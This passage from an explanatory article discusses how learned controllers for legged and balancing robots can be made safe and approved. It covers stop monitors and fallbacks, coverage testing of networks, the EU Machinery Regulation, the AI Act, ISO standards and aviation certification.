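Errors in the state estimate are harder to handle. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), filters that rely on a single estimated state tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Filters that account for every state consistent with the measurements become too conservative when it isn't clear on which side to pass an obstacle. Laboratory tests can hide this problem. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control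 Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter steered a physical quadrotor around obstacles in three flights, but a motion-capture system supplied its position. A walking robot outdoors has to estimate its own state, so tilt errors like those in Shi and colleagues' tests can make the filter act on a wrong state too.

### When the robot can't simply stop

A running biped can't immediately enter a safe resting state, as a satellite in trouble can by turning its solar panels to the Sun and waiting for instructions. In the balanced-pole model, the foot has to land v·√(z/g) ahead of the robot's centre of mass for the robot to come to rest over it, where v is the forward speed and z the height of the centre of mass. At 3 metres per second and a height of one metre, that is 0.96 metres. Many robots can't step that far, so they need several steps to stop, each on clear, firm ground. They also can't slow down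 while both feet are in the air.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the states from which a given stopping controller would safely stop a Unitree G1 humanoid as it picked up, carried and put down an object. Most failed stops occurred while the robot was picking up or placing the object, typically because its arms hit something. Stopping was much safer during steady walking.

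On recordings from five new runs of the physical robot, the monitor recognised 94.1 per cent of dangerous states, meaning those from which stopping would fail, but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of safe ones. The correct answers came from simulated stops, so these figures don't measure how often the physical robot would have stopped safely. In simulation, increasing the floor's friction reduced detection of dangerous states from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, because the feet gripped and the robot tipped over them. In another simulated test, a stricter threshold raised detection to 99.4 per cent, but with false alarms in 38 per cent of safe states. Sun and colleagues did not connect the monitor to the robot's switching logic, which they leave for future work.

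For some movements, the fallback has to finish the manoeuvre instead of stopping it. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, the robot rarely crossed with a filter designed only to avoid danger. A filter designed to reach the far side as well often got it across, but the robot was liable to fall on landing. The most successful filter also required it to stay safe after landing, and this filter worked on the physical robot. Learned fallbacks can also withstand stronger forces than those used in training. In *MAGICS* (2024), one kept a physical Go2 standing for 25 seconds while a person pulled it with peak forces above 120 newtons, compared with at most 50 in training.

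These results partly answer the objection by showing that legged robots can have useful fallbacks. But a learned fallback or monitor is another unproven network, so Simplex's original guarantee no longer applies, and engineers have to test the whole system statistically, as they would the network alone. Where no fallback can prevent a fall, engineers can still try to reduce the damage. *SafeFall* (2025) uses one network to predict unavoidable falls and another to protect the robot's fragile parts as it lands. The system ran on a physical G1 during falls, including when a rope tripped the robot while it was running at 3 metres per second.

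## Getting a learned controller approved for use

Once a network has passed its tests and has a guard around it, somebody still has to accept the robot as safe enough to sell or operate. For most machines sold in the European Union, the manufacturer does this itself and signs a declaration. Some riskier machines need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess them. The aviation authority decides for aircraft. All of these assessors ask much the same questions: what could hurt someone, what the machine must therefore do or never do, what evidence shows that the software complies, and what happens when the software changes.

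### A PD loop and a network before the assessor

Suppose the robot's swinging shin could trap a technician's hand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets out how to analyse such a hazard, and the process is largely the same whether a neural network or a linear controller computes the torque. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. It then reduces the risk by redesign if possible, otherwise by guards and protective devices, and by warnings only as a last resort.

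Say the analysis produces three requirements. A joint that starts at rest must reach its target without overshooting, the commanded torque must never exceed 30 newton-metres, and the torque must be zero while the stop signal is on. A PD program can meet them in four lines:

1. Set u = k_p(θ* − θ) − k_d·ω.
2. If u is above 30, set it to 30.
3. If u is below −30, set it to −30.
4. If the stop signal is on, set u to 0.

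Lines 2 and 3 are there because of the torque limit, and line 4 because of the stop signal. The gains can be traced to the remaining requirement, that the joint not overshoot. In the frictionless model, the joint meets this requirement if k_d² is at least 4k_pJ, where J is the shin's moment of inertia, so gains of k_p = 20 and k_d = 2 work for any shin with J up to 0.05 kg·m².

Engineers can then test every line. Tests with only small movements never run line 2. A coverage tool, which records the lines that have run, shows that line 2 was missed, and the engineer adds a test with a large error.

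A network would replace line 1. One that reads the error and the velocity and has two layers of 64 units has 4,417 parameters, and its program does the same multiplications for every reading. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case is therefore enough for 100 per cent coverage. Coverage would still be 100 per cent with random weights, so it is not evidence that the joint moves correctly.

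No one can trace any single weight to the overshoot requirement either, because the weights produce each movement together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to this shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. But a large trained matrix has the same problem. Nobody could give a reason for each of the 6,392 gains in the linear humanoid policy. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, had a physical reason for each of the 13 connections they left open on Digit.

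The difference grows when the controllers are changed later. If the engineer raises k_p to 22 for the heaviest permitted shin, k_d must rise to about 2.1 according to the formula. Lines 2 to 4 and the evidence for them stay the same. But retraining the network changes all 4,417 parameters, and the engineer can't tell which movements have changed by comparing the old and new values.

| Assessor's question | PD loop | Network |
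|---|---|---|
| What could hurt someone? | Hazard analysis | Same analysis, plus any learning planned after sale |
| Which requirement does each part serve? | Every line and gain has one | Clear for the limits placed after the network, but not for single weights |
| Have tests exercised all the code? | A coverage tool finds the gaps | One test runs every line |
| Is the behaviour right? | Short calculation and tests | Statistical tests, and a proof if the network and plant are simple enough |
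| What must be checked after a change? | The changed part and whatever depends on it | All of the network's behaviour |

### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, which would cover many of the experimental robots described so far. On other machines, control system faults and errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing may prevent moving parts from stopping. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A log must also keep a record of each version of the safety software for five years after its upload.

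Extra rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The strictest rule concerns *safety functions*, which carry out a protective measure and could increase risk if they fail. If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs one, the manufacturer can't approve it alone and must involve a notified body, as draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm.

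It is unclear whether this rule covers a network that stops learning before it is sold. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, argues that it can, if the designers built the system to adapt its behaviour based on what it learned in training. On a narrower reading, "self-evolving" covers only machines that change during use, which would exclude a network with fixed weights. The European Commission's guide could settle the matter, but it is unfinished. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the expert group approved some temporary chapters on 5 November 2026, but these explain only the safety requirements, not the whole Regulation. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer that wants to use a frozen network for a safety function should plan to involve a notified body.

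The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added requirements for high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU postponed those requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028 and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

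Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring self-evolving safety systems to record data on their decisions and keep it for a year. However, the record is only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so this rule gives the driver no right to see it. The delay is no longer than for other products. What the new requirements will contain is more uncertain, and Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* also concludes that their effectiveness depends on the Commission's text.

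### Standards for robots

Laws of this kind set goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO published the current edition in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). It was the first major revision since 2011 and made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the danger also depends on the tool and workplace added later. Its scope doesn't distinguish between learned and designed controllers.

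No finished industrial standard covers robots that balance. BSI, the British standards body, published the case for writing one. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Yet companies already use balancing robots in their facilities. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels, and ISO lists it as a committee draft. A separate ISO working draft for industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots.

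The robot standards build on IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. It ranks these functions in four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a function in continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and showing that by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Engineers can calculate the rate for hardware from the failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard relies instead on careful development, with written specifications, reviews, tests and control of changes. For a neural network, as with the knee, much of that evidence is missing or proves little.

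ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, begins to fill this gap. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. It covers risk factors and available methods, but as a technical report it offers only guidance, not requirements that a product could meet.

### An approved network in aviation

Aviation ranks software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose a level D function for an early approval by the FAA, the American aviation authority. The function uses a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation.

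In the process Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, Collins submitted a paper on the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this new kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle novel questions case by case. The network had to meet the full standard for its level, even though it was a small part of a larger system.

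Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new learning algorithms if the applicant supplies enough evidence. This is convincing for an advisory function, but a motor controller is much harder to certify. A pilot can ignore a bad altitude recommendation, but nobody can check a robot's torque commands 500 times a second. Collins can also use the older algorithm to get a reference answer for any flight, while a network trained by trial and error usually has no such reference.

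The FAA's 2024 roadmap follows the same cautious approach. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The first approvals will go to fixed networks in low-criticality functions. The roadmap is a strategy and doesn't set detailed certification rules.

Europe's aviation agency, EASA, is writing general guidance before it approves applications. The guidance centers on *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The applicant must be able to trace the final network back through its training runs to the original data, test it on independent data, and put a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. If engineers convert the network to run on an aircraft's computer, they must show that the conversion didn't degrade it.

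According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only networks trained offline on examples with known answers, and none at levels A or B. A reinforcement-learning policy that keeps an unstable aircraft in the air would fail both conditions. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed new issue of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The formal rules are also still proposals. EASA published a first set of detailed specifications for comment in November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* on plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each field of aviation.

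Both authorities could eventually rely on a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first version is to cover only levels C and D. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

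The FAA worries that this standard focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, and show that the deployed system meets them. This is a strong objection for controllers trained in simulation, because even perfect training records would not have revealed the errors in the Laikago's simulator.

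An assessor would therefore also need evidence about the simulator and the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an established method for building a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It demonstrates the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding or running out of energy, which is still some way from getting a real robot approved.

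The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Learned or self-changing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Law; applies from 20 January 2027 | Notified body if a self-evolving system performs a safety function |
| AI Act, as amended | Law; high-risk rules for products from 2 August 2028 | Matching rules for machinery still to be written |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Published standard | No distinction in its scope |
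| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Scope depends on balancing, not on learning |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published guidance | Methods for AI in safety functions |
| EASA guidance | Issue 2 published; Issue 03 proposed | Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning |
| EASA specifications | Proposal | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Levels C and D; reinforcement learning to be examined separately |
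| FAA roadmap | Published strategy | Fixed networks first |

### Keeping the network out of the safety function

A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot now can avoid most of these questions by giving the network no safety function. For example, a network might decide how a robot arm picks up parts, while a laser scanner monitors the floor and a separate safety controller with conventional software cuts the motors' power and applies the brakes when somebody comes close. The assessor examines the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. The safety evidence doesn't depend on the network moving the arm correctly, so it remains valid after retraining as long as the arm's reach, load and stopping time stay within the assessed limits.

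The detection distance for such a system is simple to calculate. If the arm stops within 0.5 seconds and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the scanner must detect the person at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus a margin for measurement error. A fence with a locked gate is a simpler way to keep people away from the moving arm.

If people have to work beside the arm, the safety controller can limit its speed and force instead. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so an arm that strikes with an effective mass of 4 kilograms carries 8 joules at 2 metres per second, but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The limits don't make every contact safe, for example if the arm is holding a knife. They also make the robot slower and weaker, which may remove the reason for using a network.

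This separation is a good solution for arms and slow wheeled robots, and it largely removes the need to approve the network's own behaviour. It doesn't help with Ståhl and Romani's forklift, because there the AI system is the protective device.

### When stopping means falling

The arrangement depends on the robot being safe once its motors stop, and a balancing robot isn't. In the model of a one-metre pole, a one-degree lean grows to 30 degrees about 1.3 seconds after the power goes off. If the 48-kilogram Digit falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, that releases about 330 joules. Limiting the motors' speed or force doesn't reduce that energy, because it comes from gravity.

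A robot that collapses when somebody presses the stop button also seems to violate the Machinery Regulation. The robot stops unimpeded, as the Regulation requires, but its moving parts fall, which the Regulation prohibits. The Regulation does allow for requirements that the state of the art can't fully meet, but the design must then come as close as possible to meeting them.

Defenders of separation can reply that a fall hurts nobody if nobody is within range, and they are right about a robot in a fenced area. The fence protects people, so the network's ability to keep the robot balanced matters only for preventing damage to the robot and interruptions to its work. A gantry that catches the robot has a similar effect, though it restricts where the robot can go.

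The argument that separate safety hardware makes the balance controller irrelevant is much weaker when the robot shares a floor with people. Suppose a robot 1.75 metres tall needs 3 seconds to kneel safely. To finish before a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second comes within its falling range, it must start when that person is still about 6.5 metres away. In a busy warehouse, it would spend much of the day kneeling. It also depends on its balance controller for the 3 seconds it takes to kneel.

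At that point, keeping the robot upright is a protective measure whose failure would increase the risk to people nearby, so the balance controller appears to meet the Regulation's definition of a safety function. If the controller is a neural network and counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. A proven fallback controller could take over the safety function, but walking robots usually lack one. Until ISO 25785-1, the industrial standard for balancing robots, is finished, a manufacturer has to argue its case from the Regulation's general requirements.
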